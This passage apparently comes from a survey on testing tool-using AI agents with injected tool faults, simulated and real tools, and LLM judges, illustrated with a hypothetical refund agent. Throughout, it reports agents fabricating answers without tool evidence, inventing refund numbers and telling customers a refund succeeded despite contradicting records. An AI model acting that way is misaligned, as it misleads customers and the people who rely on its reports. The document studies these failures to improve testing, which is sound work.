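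Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs in which people had marked the critical step. The next table shows how often the judge chose exactly that step, first without AgentRx's constraints and checklist, then with the best version of AgentRx for each group.

| Source of the runs | Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service for an online shop | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
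| Faults in cloud services | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Runs from two earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The improvement is clear for the shop and the earlier collections, but small for the other two groups. Choosing the best version for each group after seeing the results makes AgentRx look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use. For the cloud services, the best version used only the checklist, not the recorded violations. Even with help, the judge chose the wrong step in more than half of the long runs, so its choice is only a place for developers to start reading. The tests used GPT-5, which is older than the current frontier models. The cheaper version of AgentRx cost $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

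The recorded violations can also mislead the judge. In one cloud run, a database query failed because of a problem with the service's address, but most of the violations were about how the agent made the query. This kind of mistake matters in fault-injection tests because the judge blames the agent for the tool's failure. In another run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF file. AgentRx instead pointed to step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent as a later consequence of that assumption.

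### How many alarms are real

A detector that raises many false alarms creates a lot of work. In *ABTest*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI without injecting tool faults. They collected 400 problems that users had reported and separated the users' workflows from the operations that went wrong. A language model combined these into 647 new test cases, such as creating two files, deleting one and checking that the other still exists.

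ABTest records the commands, file changes and messages in each run. Automatic checks then look for actions that don't match the instructions and for unexpected changes to files. In one run, the agent deleted a test report as instructed, then ran the tests again, which recreated the report.

Across five combinations of agent and model, ABTest raised 1,573 alarms. Two of the researchers reviewed each alarm and confirmed 642, or 40.8%. The confirmed share ranged from 23.1% for Claude Code with Claude 3.5 Haiku to 59.9% for Codex CLI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so the same checks can be much less reliable for one agent than for another. Most of the confirmed problems (368) were minor, and 134 were critical. A developer would therefore have to review about 12 alarms to find one critical problem. Dai and colleagues don't report how many problems the checks missed. All the models they used are small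 or old by current standards.

Ahmed, Feng and colleagues (2026) report far fewer false alarms with *SpecOps*, a system that checks more than the trace. SpecOps tests agents that handle email, manage files or answer questions about company policy. It uses language models to write each test, prepare the data, operate the agent through its screen and look for bugs. In the last stage, an "investigator" checks the email account or files for changes, and a judge compares the findings and screenshots with the expected result. In one example, the agent replies to an email with the right figures but signs it "[your name]". The investigator finds the message in the sent folder, and the judge reports the bug.

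In 99 tests of five agents, SpecOps found 164 real bugs, raised 15 false alarms and missed 26 bugs that human annotators found in the same runs. Its precision (the share of alarms that are real) is 164/179, or 92%, and its recall is 164/190, or 86%, for an F1 score of 0.89. For comparison, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write fixed test scripts in advance, which found 13 real bugs and raised 58 false alarms. The scripts often relied on the agent's own account instead of checking the environment, and about half failed to send the agent its task.

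SpecOps has more than twice the precision of ABTest, but the two figures are not a direct comparison of the detectors because the agents, tasks and definitions of a bug differ. The number of bugs available to find also differs, which affects precision because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when real failures are rare. SpecOps worked with 190 bugs in 99 tests, while ABTest's 642 confirmed problems came from 3,235 runs.

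For example, suppose a detector for the refund agent catches 90% of failed runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a fault-injection test where 500 of 1,000 runs fail, it raises 450 real alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are real. In the shop's daily work, perhaps only 10 of 1,000 runs fail. The same detector raises 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so 15% of its alarms are real. Precision measured in tests with injected faults is therefore a poor guide to precision in production.

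### When the judge cannot see the tool calls

A judge usually reads a text version of the trace, which a program produces from the original record. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which this program copied the agents' messages and the tool responses but left out every tool call. Agents often make a call without writing a message, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess were blank.

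The 60 steps came from 30 runs. In each run, the judge assessed one step people had marked as incorrect and an earlier one they had marked as correct. Xia and colleagues restored the missing calls and repeated the test with five judges. The next table shows how many steps each judge flagged with the calls missing and with them restored. The text given to the judge ended at the step being assessed, and a step counts as flagged only if the judge objected to it twice.

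| Judge | Incorrect steps flagged (of 30) | Correct steps flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 |

Without the calls, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged about as many correct steps as incorrect ones. Checking only the incorrect steps would have hidden this problem, because Luna gave them 22 flags without the calls and 20 with complete data. Claude Opus 5 responded more sensibly, declining to decide at least once on every blank step. But the test counted these replies as no error flagged, so Opus appeared to miss almost every error.

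The missing calls also accounted for most of the apparent benefit of judging a step with the rest of the run in view rather than immediately. With the calls missing, seeing the rest of the run raised the number of incorrect steps Claude Opus 5 flagged from 2 to 17, and the number of correct steps it flagged from 0 to 2. With the calls restored, the number of incorrect steps flagged rose only from 20 to 22, and the number of correct steps flagged stayed at 2.

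None of the existing safeguards caught the problem. The files matched their recorded hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, but a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. Two separate checking programs reported no problems with the real files. Both checked that every tool call had a response but didn't check that every response had a call, so they accepted a response that Xia and colleagues had planted without a matching call. The study covers only one system, which the team chose because they had already found the omission there, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

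Xia and colleagues recommend testing the conversion with a message that contains only a tool call, to check that it keeps the tool's name, the arguments and the call's position in the run. The refund agent's first four steps could all be messages of this kind. If the conversion dropped the calls, the judge's input would show "request timed out" twice but not the agent's two attempts to pay the customer. The judge might still flag the invented refund number, and the tester would then have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

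## What real, simulated and hybrid tool settings each expose

No published study appears to have run the same agents with real, simulated and hybrid tools while choosing inputs by coverage and detecting failures from traces. The evidence on how the three settings compare is therefore indirect and comes from studies that each include part of such an experiment.

| Study | Inputs | Tool settings | What it measures |
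|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues (FLARE) | Coverage guides the choice | Each application's own tools | Failures that a language model finds in the logs |
| Gurram (pilot) | Fixed tasks | Real and simulated | Fabrication |
| Zhang and colleagues (Gecko) | Fixed tasks | Fully simulated and hybrid | Task success after a rehearsal |
| Wang and colleagues (MCP-Persona) | 50 recorded calls | Real and simulated | Match between responses |

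FLARE's method comes closest, but Hui and colleagues did not alter tool responses. It is therefore unknown how many more tool failures the same inputs would have exposed when combined with injected faults.

### Why working tools hide failures

A tester who uses only working tools has to wait for one to fail. Suppose each tool call has a 0.5% chance of failing and a long conversation with the refund agent takes eight calls. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the share of runs with at least one failure is

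1 − (1 − 0.005)⁸ ≈ 3.9%.

If 3.9% of runs contain a failure, a tester needs about 250 runs (10 / 0.039) to see ten with a failure. Injection can put a fault in every run, so ten runs are enough if the agent calls the affected tool each time.

A particular fault takes much longer to appear. If the agent calls issue_refund once per run and 0.5% of those calls fail, it takes about 2,000 runs to collect ten failures. Suppose the money moved anyway in one in ten of those failures, as it did in the refund agent's first faulted run. It then takes about 20,000 runs to collect ten of these lost responses, and even those may not reveal the agent's mistake. If the agent pays twice after 20% of lost responses, the chance of seeing no double payment in all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

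Real failures are often not independent, because an outage can affect many calls at once. In the extreme case, all eight calls in a run fail or none do. The same 0.5% per-call failure rate then affects only 0.5% of runs, and the tester needs 2,000 runs instead of 250. With 250 runs, the tester would usually see at most two affected runs.

Failure rates also differ between tools. If seven of the eight calls each fail 0.1% of the time and the eighth fails 3.3% of the time, about 4% of runs still include a failure. But the eighth call causes about four in five of these failures, so the tester learns little about how the agent reacts when the other tools fail.

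*STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents in realistic scenarios, gives the causes of failed calls for three groups of tools.

| Tools | Share of all calls | Most common causes of failed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Command line and sessions | 79.8% | Errors in commands or scripts (53.3%), missing resources or paths (27.3%) |
| Files | 13.4% | Missing resources or paths (59.5%), errors while the tool runs (33.3%) |
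| Stored state and messages | 6.7% | Errors while the tool runs (100%) |

These figures show why calls failed, not how often, so they can't replace the 0.5% in the calculation. They suggest that the agent itself causes many tool failures, for example by writing a faulty script or guessing a path that doesn't exist. Such failures are common even when every tool works, and a weaker agent will cause more of them. Runs with working tools therefore produce many errors caused by the agent but few outages or lost responses. A random injector is better for testing outages and lost responses, since it makes calls fail whether or not the agent did anything wrong.

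### How injection changes the mix of failures

Injection makes failures more frequent, but it can produce combinations of failures that agents rarely meet. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with adjustable task length and difficulty, rejected each tool call at random with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to imitate timeouts and service errors. Performance fell noticeably at 0.1 for every task length and difficulty, and fell further at 0.3. Tasks with more gaps to fill and more misleading options were especially sensitive.

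The next table applies these probabilities to a run with eight independent calls.

| Chance that a call fails | Runs with at least one failure | Runs with at least two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% |
| 30% | 94% | 74% |

At a 0.5% failure rate, fewer than one in fifty of the affected runs contain a second failure, compared with about four in five at 30%. An agent that can recover from one timeout but fails after three would therefore look fairly robust at the lower rate and fragile at the higher one. The score at 30% is useful for finding the agent's limits, but it is a poor guide to how often customers will have a problem.

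*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) injects only one fault at a time. If failures are independent and rare, most affected runs in production would also have just one. But an outage can make both a lookup and a payment fail in the same run. To cover outages, testers therefore have to inject related faults together rather than raise the failure rate for every call.

### The same tasks with real and simulated tools

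The most direct comparison of real and simulated tools is a pilot by Gurram. Four OpenAI models each attempted the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, for a total of 320 pairs of runs. The tasks included answering questions, writing code, navigating the web and analysing data. The real tools were DuckDuckGo search, a sandboxed Python interpreter, a calculator and a reader for approved files.

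Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent gave a confident answer without any successful tool calls. The next table shows the number of fabricated runs per 80 tasks, calculated where necessary from the published percentages and differences. The last two columns show the number of tasks on which a model fabricated an answer in only one of the two settings.

| Model | Simulated tools | Real tools | Only with simulated tools | Only with real tools |
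|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| All four | 44 | 37 | 20 | 13 |

Overall, agents fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real tools, a difference of −2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 1.2). Before the test, Gurram had decided to treat the settings as equivalent if the difference was reliably smaller than 10 points in either direction, and the combined result met this condition.

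GPT-4.1 did not meet it. Its fabrication rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools, with an interval from −17.2 to −0.8. The tools may have caused this difference, but the evidence is weak. The model's two runs differed on only 11 tasks, split nine to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With four models tested, one such result is not surprising.

The 10-point margin is also wide for a behaviour this rare. A 9-point reduction with real tools would have eliminated about two thirds of the fabrication and still fallen within the margin.

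A more serious limit is that the definition gives the tools little chance to affect the result. Agents called a tool in 84.7% of runs in both settings. In 23 of the 33 pairs with different outcomes, the model called a tool in one run but not the other, a choice it made before any tool had run. Only one pair differed in how the tools ran. The pilot therefore mostly compares decisions models made before they saw a response. If a real search returned only the first page of results and the agent treated that page as complete, the pilot would not count the answer as fabricated, because the tool call succeeded.

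Gurram therefore calls the pilot exploratory and does not use it to validate the simulated tools in the main experiments, which had different tasks. All four models are older than current frontier models. The result suggests only that simulated tools don't make these models much more likely to answer without using a tool.

Other results from Gurram suggest that changing the harness can have a larger effect than changing the tools. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs when it had to write them as text, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in function calling. GPT-4o mini's success rate without injected faults rose from 28.2% to 54.5% when the harness showed it which parameters the tools expected. A tester who moves from simulated to real tools and changes the harness at the same time can't tell which change caused a difference in the results.

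The harness can also change an error before the model reads it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* lists several ways agent frameworks do this. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance for the model. OpenAI's Agents SDK turns an exception, a program's signal that something went wrong, into a message to the model, and developers can customize this step. Claude Code lets developers add context after a failed call. A simulator that inserts "request timed out" directly into the model's input skips this code. The test may then show how the model handles a bare error message that it would never receive in the working product.

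### What Gecko's comparison measures

The closest evidence on hybrid tools comes from Gecko by Zhang and colleagues, whose rehearsals combined real reads with simulated changes. Six of the 13 retail tools and six of the 12 airline tools were read-only. The next table compares GPT-5-mini's average success rates across the two domains with and without a rehearsal.

| Rehearsal | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
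| None | 65.3% |
| All tools simulated | 67.4% |
| Real reads, simulated changes | 71.8% |

The hybrid rehearsal raised success by 6.5 points, compared with 2.1 points for the fully simulated one. With every tool simulated, Gecko had to generate fictional bookings and flights, and a plan built on a fictional flight is of little use when the agent has to book a real one. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because, with four runs per task, chance alone could easily move the difference by about 3 points.

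These figures measure task success. In every row, the agent performs the final task with the benchmark's working tools, and only the rehearsal differs. Nobody injected faults or counted the mistakes each rehearsal revealed. A rehearsal is also meant to help the agent succeed, rather than to expose the cases where it fails, as a robustness test should. The comparison still gives testers a reason to prefer real reads, because invented records can mislead an agent before any deliberate fault occurs.

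Gecko combines simulated and real tools in a second way on tasks with several user requests. The agent rehearses its response to each request with simulated tools, then carries it out with real ones, so the next request starts from the correct state and simulator errors cannot build up over the conversation. Testers could do something similar by updating the simulated order record from a fixed copy of the shop's database before each new customer message. A single error can still do harm, though. Zhang and colleagues note that one wrong tool call is enough to fail a task under the benchmark's scoring.

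The Gecko paper recommends against treating its simulator as an accurate replacement for every tool. Gecko is less suitable when responses depend on specialised knowledge missing from the specification, the exact state of a running program or a database that changes quickly. It also can't yet simulate tools that return non-text output, such as video. Using real tools for lookups solves only part of this problem. For example, the agent may read that one seat is free, and another customer may take it a second later. The real booking tool would reject the agent's request, but a simulated one that relies on the earlier lookup would confirm it.

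### What real systems add

Some engineers think simulated tools hide the failures that matter most. *The Integration Test Mirage* (2026), from the engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that mocked responses are too perfect because they return complete lists at once and report success cleanly, while real services often split long results into pages (pagination).

Pagination could affect the refund agent if look_up_order accepted a customer's name instead of an order number. Suppose the customer has 23 orders, and the real tool returns 20 and a code for requesting the next page. The kettle order is on the second page. An agent that ignores the code will tell the customer there is no such order. A mock that returns all 23 orders cannot reveal this failure.

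Simulators can also leave gaps in error codes and changes of state. For example, the documentation-only Lark simulator that Wang and colleagues tested lacked the server's specific error codes. An agent that mistakes a missing-permission code for a temporary fault may keep retrying, but a test can't show this if the simulator never returns that code. Changes of state matter because a write that has no effect can look successful. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* criticizes simulated files, prepared error messages and writes that do nothing partly for this reason.

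Some tests need a running environment. Zhou and colleagues describe eight ways an agent's use of tools can go wrong, and link some of them to problems that developers have reported. The eight include a tool that reports success without changing anything, so that the agent may repeat the action forever, and a tool that fails because the agent skipped a necessary earlier call. Zhou and colleagues found that testing four of the eight requires a sandbox or a live service, and left those four to a later version of AgentRobustBench. A sandbox would be enough for many such tests, so they don't all need a live service.

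*ToolRobustBench* (2026) uses deterministic local tools and contains 15,456 test cases, each with one kind of alteration. Agents that did well without alterations did much worse with them, especially when the researchers altered the tool's output. The researchers caution that their tools can't represent everything a live service does. They expect the broad findings to carry over where the harness records comparable details of the calls and responses, but this still needs to be tested on live services.

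Real tools also contain silent failures that nobody planted. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* audited ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for agents. The audit used a language model to test 63 main tools, and two researchers then reviewed 15 randomly chosen tools by hand, with 198 test cases. They repeated the calls, looked up the expected data on the services' websites, and considered whether the model had misunderstood what a tool was supposed to do. The study reports only the results that people had verified. A real tool can require this much work because the tester doesn't know in advance which responses are wrong, whereas with a planted fault they do.

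The size of the overall gap is unclear. A second post, tianpan.co's *Eval Passed, With All Tools Mocked* (2026), gives the example of an agent that scored 91% in evaluation but succeeded only 68% of the time in production. It doesn't identify the agent, and mocked tools may not explain the 23-point difference, since customers may have made harder requests than those in the test cases. The post recommends testing with mocks first and gradually introducing real tools, which is sensible even without the figures.

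Simulated tools are weakest when testers don't yet know how the real tool behaves, so real tools are most valuable for discovering that behaviour. Once a tester has seen the second page of orders or the specific permission error, a simulator can reproduce it, much as the one that Wang and colleagues built from observed calls did. The simulator can then repeat the behaviour easily and combine it with faults that would be dangerous to cause on a live service.

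### New, more frequent and simulator-made failures

A simulated or hybrid test usually produces more failed runs than a test with working tools. The increase can have different causes, and each requires a different response from the tester.

| Kind of failure | Example for the refund agent | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New | It pays €80 after a lost response, but has never paid twice with working tools | Confirm that the real service can lose a response after paying |
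| More frequent | It invents refund numbers after timeouts, but occasionally also when all tools work | Compare the rates with and without the fault |
| Caused by the simulator | It gives up because the simulator demands a currency code that the real service doesn't need | Repeat the same call on the real service or a faithful copy |

"New" here means new to the tester, because the injected fault triggers a weakness the agent already has. A double payment could happen in production, but a few hundred runs with working tools would probably never show it.

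Gurram's experiment with a changed argument helps separate failures caused by the change from ordinary variation between runs. Of 1,085 pairs of runs, 286 went wrong only with the changed argument and 47 only without it. The change is very unlikely to have helped the agent, so most of the 47 probably reflect chance, and some of the 286 must too. The net difference of 239 pairs, or 22% of the total, is therefore a better estimate of the change's effect than the full 286.

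In 157 of the 286 failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 152 of these, its original argument had been right before the injector changed it, so its mistake was failing to notice the wrong response and try again. In another 48 runs, the agent left out a necessary call. A further 39 ended in a refusal, and 27 contained a fabrication. The remaining 15 had wrong values in the answer or only invalid tool calls.

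Fabrication also occurred without the fault, so the fault at most made it more frequent. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated in 8.2% of runs with unchanged arguments and 12.6% of runs with a changed argument. For GPT-4o mini, the share was about 12% in both. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of runs contain different numbers of tasks. But a tester who looked only at the faulted runs could blame the fault for fabrications that would have happened anyway.

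Testers need a check outside the simulator to identify failures that the simulator itself caused. A tester should expect about 31 of every 100 reported failures to be false, at the rate annotators found for ToolEmu in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. The simulator by Castellani and colleagues tended to reject valid calls, so testers using a similar one can start by checking unexplained error messages.

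The test task can also be at fault. *EDGEGEN* (2026) describes a system that generates unusual tasks for tool-using agents, along with the conditions a successful run should meet. The system's developers had people sort failed runs from two benchmarks by cause. Most failures were the agent's mistakes, such as looking up a reservation before verifying the customer's identity, but a minority came from the generated tasks. The developers also examined runs that appeared to succeed, because a language model judging the results can accept a bad run.

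A tester can estimate how much each cause contributes by running the same tasks under several conditions. The figures below are made up and assume 200 runs of the refund agent per row.

| Condition | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real tools in a sandbox, no fault | 10 | 5% |
| Simulated tools, no fault | 24 | 12% |
| Real lookups and simulated payments, no fault | 12 | 6% |
| Simulated tools, payment times out | 80 | 40% |

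The simulator adds about 7 points to the failure rate before anyone injects a fault. Using real lookups removes 6 of these points, which suggests that the simulated order records cause most of the false failures. The timeout adds another 28 points. That figure assumes that the simulator causes about as many failures with the timeout as without it. The tester can check this by reading a sample of the traces, or by adding a row with real lookups and a payment that times out.

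The 40% failure rate should not be mistaken for a forecast. If payment calls time out in 0.5% of real runs, and each timeout raises the chance of failure by 28 points, timeouts cause an additional failure in

0.005 × 0.28 = 0.14% of runs,

or about 14 of every 10,000. The ordinary failures in the first row would affect about 500. The shop may still want to fix the timeout first if those 14 failures are double payments and most of the 500 are harmless delays.

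## What SSCBench says a fault-injection test can prove

A higher failure rate under an injected fault suggests that the fault did damage, but it doesn't show whether the agent ignored a warning or never received one. *SSCBench* examines this difference using 120 test cases built for the study, rather than an audit of published tests, to find out which conclusions such tests can support.

### The same false message in three runs

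Suppose issue_refund returns "confirmed, refund no. 77", but no money moves. The order record, which the agent can look up, still shows "refunds: none". The run could continue in three ways.

| What the agent does next | When it sees the contradiction |
|---|---|
| Looks up the order, then tells the customer that the refund went through | Before it uses the false confirmation |
| Tells the customer that the refund went through, then looks up the order | Afterwards |
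| Tells the customer that the refund went through and stops | Never |

A test that counts false messages records three identical failures. But only the agent that looked up the order first ignored contradicting evidence. The others sent their messages without checking first, a separate weakness that needs a different fix.

The researchers express this as a condition. An agent adopts a fault (A = 1) if it treats the false information as true in a message or tool call. T_E is the step by which enough contradicting evidence has reached the agent, and T_S is the first step after the fault at which the agent uses the fact in question, rightly or wrongly. The agent adopted the fault despite timely evidence if

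A = 1 and T_E < T_S.

Evidence has to meet five conditions, shown here for the false confirmation:

- **Authority:** the order record is at least as reliable a source on refunds as the confirmation.
- **Entity:** the record concerns order 1042 and not another order.
- **Scope:** the agent reads the record after the attempted refund. An earlier record would show no refund in any case.
- **Independence:** the injector has not altered the record to match the false confirmation.
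- **Sufficiency:** given what the agent knows about the task and its tools, the record is enough to contradict the confirmation.

Under the last condition, the researchers admit a case only if they can show a permitted series of steps that reveals the contradiction before the agent needs the fact. The old date in the refund agent's stale-record run suggests that the record may be out of date, but it doesn't contradict "refunds: none". If none of the agent's tools can return a current record, the researchers would have to leave this case out. The timeout doesn't fit the method, because "request timed out" makes no false claim about the money.

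### Four faults and 1,191 runs

The cases use the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with 30 cases for each of four faults. The first fault moves a trip's return date to before the outbound flight. The second changes the payment type on a booking but keeps the payment's identifier. The third changes an option of an ordered item, and the fourth blocks a change to a reservation while the tool reports success.

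The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the false claim and the evidence that would contradict it.
2. Show that an agent could obtain this evidence in time.
3. Run the task without the fault, and continue only if the model solves it.
4. Inject the fault and confirm that the altered response reached the agent.
5. Use the trace to establish when the evidence arrived and when the agent first used the fact.

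Five models completed 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault took effect in 1,189. The main analysis uses one run per model and case.

With the first two faults, the contradicting evidence was in the same response as the false information, so agents always had it in time. They still adopted the impossible return date in all 149 runs and the wrong payment type in 89 of 150. These results do support the claim that agents overlook contradictions in the information they have.

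The suppressed reservation change is harder to interpret because agents could discover the suppression only by reading the reservation again. The next table shows when they did so, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Before using the false confirmation | Afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
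| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All five | 57 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the false confirmation in 101 of the 141 runs (72%). They did so in 17 of the 57 runs in which they saw the contradiction in time (30%) and in all 84 of the others, so the 72% mostly reflects how often agents failed to check. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the false confirmation every time, but it never checked the reservation record, so these runs don't show whether it would have ignored what the record said.

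Comparing these groups doesn't prove that the evidence prevented mistakes, since the models that check may also differ in other ways. In a more informative experiment with four of the models, the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation. Runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoptions rose from 76 to 115.

Of the 27 agents that saw the contradiction only after using the false confirmation, 26 no longer maintained the confirmation at the end. Correcting themselves later doesn't undo an earlier action, so the researchers recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided the error, changed its mind or repaired the damage.

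### Reached, relevant and visible

Before attributing a failure to a fault, a tester needs to know that the altered response reached the agent, that it mattered to the task and that the detector could register its effect.

SSCBench counts only runs in which the agent received the altered response. If the tester alters the response of issue_refund, but the customer's 30 days have passed and the agent correctly never calls it, the run can't test for false confirmations. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* reports that no fault occurred in 55 of its 450 runs under the fault condition. Excluding those runs raises the drop in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%. In 17 of the 55, the agent gave a plausible answer without calling a tool. One agent converted all the units in its task from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

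Filtering runs can bias the result, however. The 22-point effect Gurram found for a wrong argument grows to 44.7 points in pairs where the faulted run made at least one call and no invalid ones. The larger figure is closer to the effect of a fault that the agent encounters. But the fault may have influenced the agent's later calls and therefore which pairs remained, so Gurram treats the figure as descriptive rather than causal.

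The altered tool response must also matter to the task. An agent that issues a refund despite a harmless error in the delivery date has not shown robustness. In SSCBench, reviewers checked that each altered fact was relevant to its task, and the analysis sets aside runs in which the agent never used the fact.

A fault can take effect without causing a visible failure. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) reports on faults planted in the code of OpenStack, a cloud platform. Language models wrote the faults used in 79 runs. The faulty code ran in 77 of these, but only 44 ended in an observable failure. In the other 33 runs, the system may have tolerated the fault, or the test may have missed its effect.

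Checking the payment ledger is a poor way to detect whether the refund agent wrongly trusted a false confirmation. If every attempted refund silently fails, the ledger shows no refund whether the agent deceives the customer or honestly reports the problem, so the tester also has to read what the agent told the customer.

SSCBench imposes only part of this requirement. An adoption must be visible in a message, a tool call or a handover to another agent, but it need not damage the final state. The researchers did not select cases by what an automatic detector could detect. They tested detectors separately, on 120 faulted runs that people had reviewed. One language-model judge, given each fault's definition, found 83% of the adoptions. But among the runs on which it gave a verdict, it also flagged 16 of the 20 in which the agent had not adopted the fault, compared with 5 of 32 clean runs. It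 seems to have often detected the fault itself and attributed it to the agent.

An adapted version of AgentRx found at least 90% of the adoptions when the trace contained the contradicting evidence, but only 9% when it did not. Such a detector would therefore miss most cases in which the agent had not checked the reservation.

### Why a faulted run needs a clean counterpart

In SSCBench, a model must solve each task once without the fault before it attempts the faulted version. This removes tasks that the model can't do, but a single success doesn't show how often the model fails at a task. To measure how a fault affects ordinary failures, testers also need the failure rate for runs without the fault.

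Suppose the refund agent fails in 3 of 20 clean runs and in 9 of 20 runs in which the payment times out. The difference is

45% − 15% = 30 percentage points.

If all the runs are independent, the standard error, which measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20) ≈ 13.7 points,

and the approximate 95% interval is

30 ± 1.96 × 13.7, or about 3 to 57 points.

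Without the clean runs, the tester might blame the timeout for the whole 45%. Even with them, the effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The formula is also rough for so few runs. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about an 8% chance of a difference at least this unlikely if the timeout had no effect. These 40 runs justify further testing but don't firmly prove that the timeout causes failures.

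Clean runs should differ from faulted ones only in the fault. The MCP experiment therefore sent its control runs through the injector too, with a setting that passes every response on unchanged. Under faults, 27 runs contained a plausible answer without evidence from tools, but so did 21 control runs, so the count under faults alone does not show a reaction to broken tools.

Detectors also need to be tested on clean versions of the faulty runs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a refund desk and created failures by changing one step in a correct run, such as leaving out the eligibility check. This produced 300 faulty runs, alongside 100 clean ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the clean run's.

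A judge that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200, depending on the type of fault. This looks like partial success, but the judge received the same text for the clean run and flagged it just as often. Its ability to detect these faults was

share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean counterparts flagged = 0.

When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of the clean runs. A smaller model caught 99% of all faulty runs but also flagged every clean one.

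### What repetition and pairing add

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many runs. With 80 runs in each condition and the same failure rates, it would extend from about 17 to 43 points. Fault-injection experiments can take thousands of runs. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports 6,814 runs across 218 tasks, with 8–13 clean runs and 15–25 faulted runs per task, though its experiment corrupted the model's weights instead of tool responses.

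Repeating one refund request 80 times shows how the agent handles that request, but not how it handles others. If the whole system is deterministic, repeating a run adds no information.

Pairing each faulted run with a clean run of the same task removes some of the variation between easy and hard tasks. If the 20 runs in each condition cover 20 different refund requests, the totals of 3 and 9 failures could come from quite different sets of pairs.

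| | Same three requests fail in both conditions | No request fails in both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in both | 3 | 0 |
| Fails only with the timeout | 6 | 9 |
| Fails only without it | 0 | 3 |
| Fails in neither | 11 | 8 |
| Chance of so uneven a split if the timeout has no effect | 3% | 15% |

The difference is 30 points in both columns, but the evidence is stronger in the left one, where every change is for the worse. If the condition made no difference, each request that fails in only one condition would be like a coin toss, and the probability of all six landing on the same side would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. Pairing doesn't help if the tester repeats one request 20 times and matches the runs arbitrarily, because the runs in a pair then have no more in common than any other two runs.

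Comparing a failed run with a fault-free one can also help explain the failure. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) presents a benchmark of 275 runs that matches faulted runs with fault-free runs on the same input. Language models had difficulty identifying and locating the faults, but seeing the fault-free run helped with some types of fault.

### The same error in a different place

Clean runs control for the task and the model, but every comparison still takes place in a particular harness. *Same Error, Different Recovery* shows how much the harness can matter. It gave 13 open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the same error text in different parts of the conversation. It always used each model's most likely output so that reruns gave identical results.

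In the first experiment, the researchers either left the error in the tool response or moved it to a note in the user's message and removed the failed call and its response. The next table shows how often four of the models took the right next step when given no advice on what to do. Each cell gives the success rate with the error in the tool response, then the rate with the note.

| Model | Temporary error: repeats the call | Error that no retry can fix: stops |
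|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 100% | 100% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% → 100% | 100% → 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% → 100% | 2% → 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% → 92% | 100% → 100% |

A tester could conclude that Qwen3-8B never retries after a temporary error or that it always does, depending on the harness. The note makes the two smaller Qwen models retry more, but also continue when they should stop.

In a second experiment, every version of the note included a sentence of advice, and the researchers varied whether the failed call stayed in the conversation. With the original tool response and no note, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of the errors that no retry could fix. It stopped after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and after 100% when the call stayed and the same note followed it in a new user message.

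The researchers then built this last version into an inference engine, the program that runs the model. On ToolMaze, it raised the success rate on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks, which are scored by the final state after several user requests, so improving one step may not change the result.

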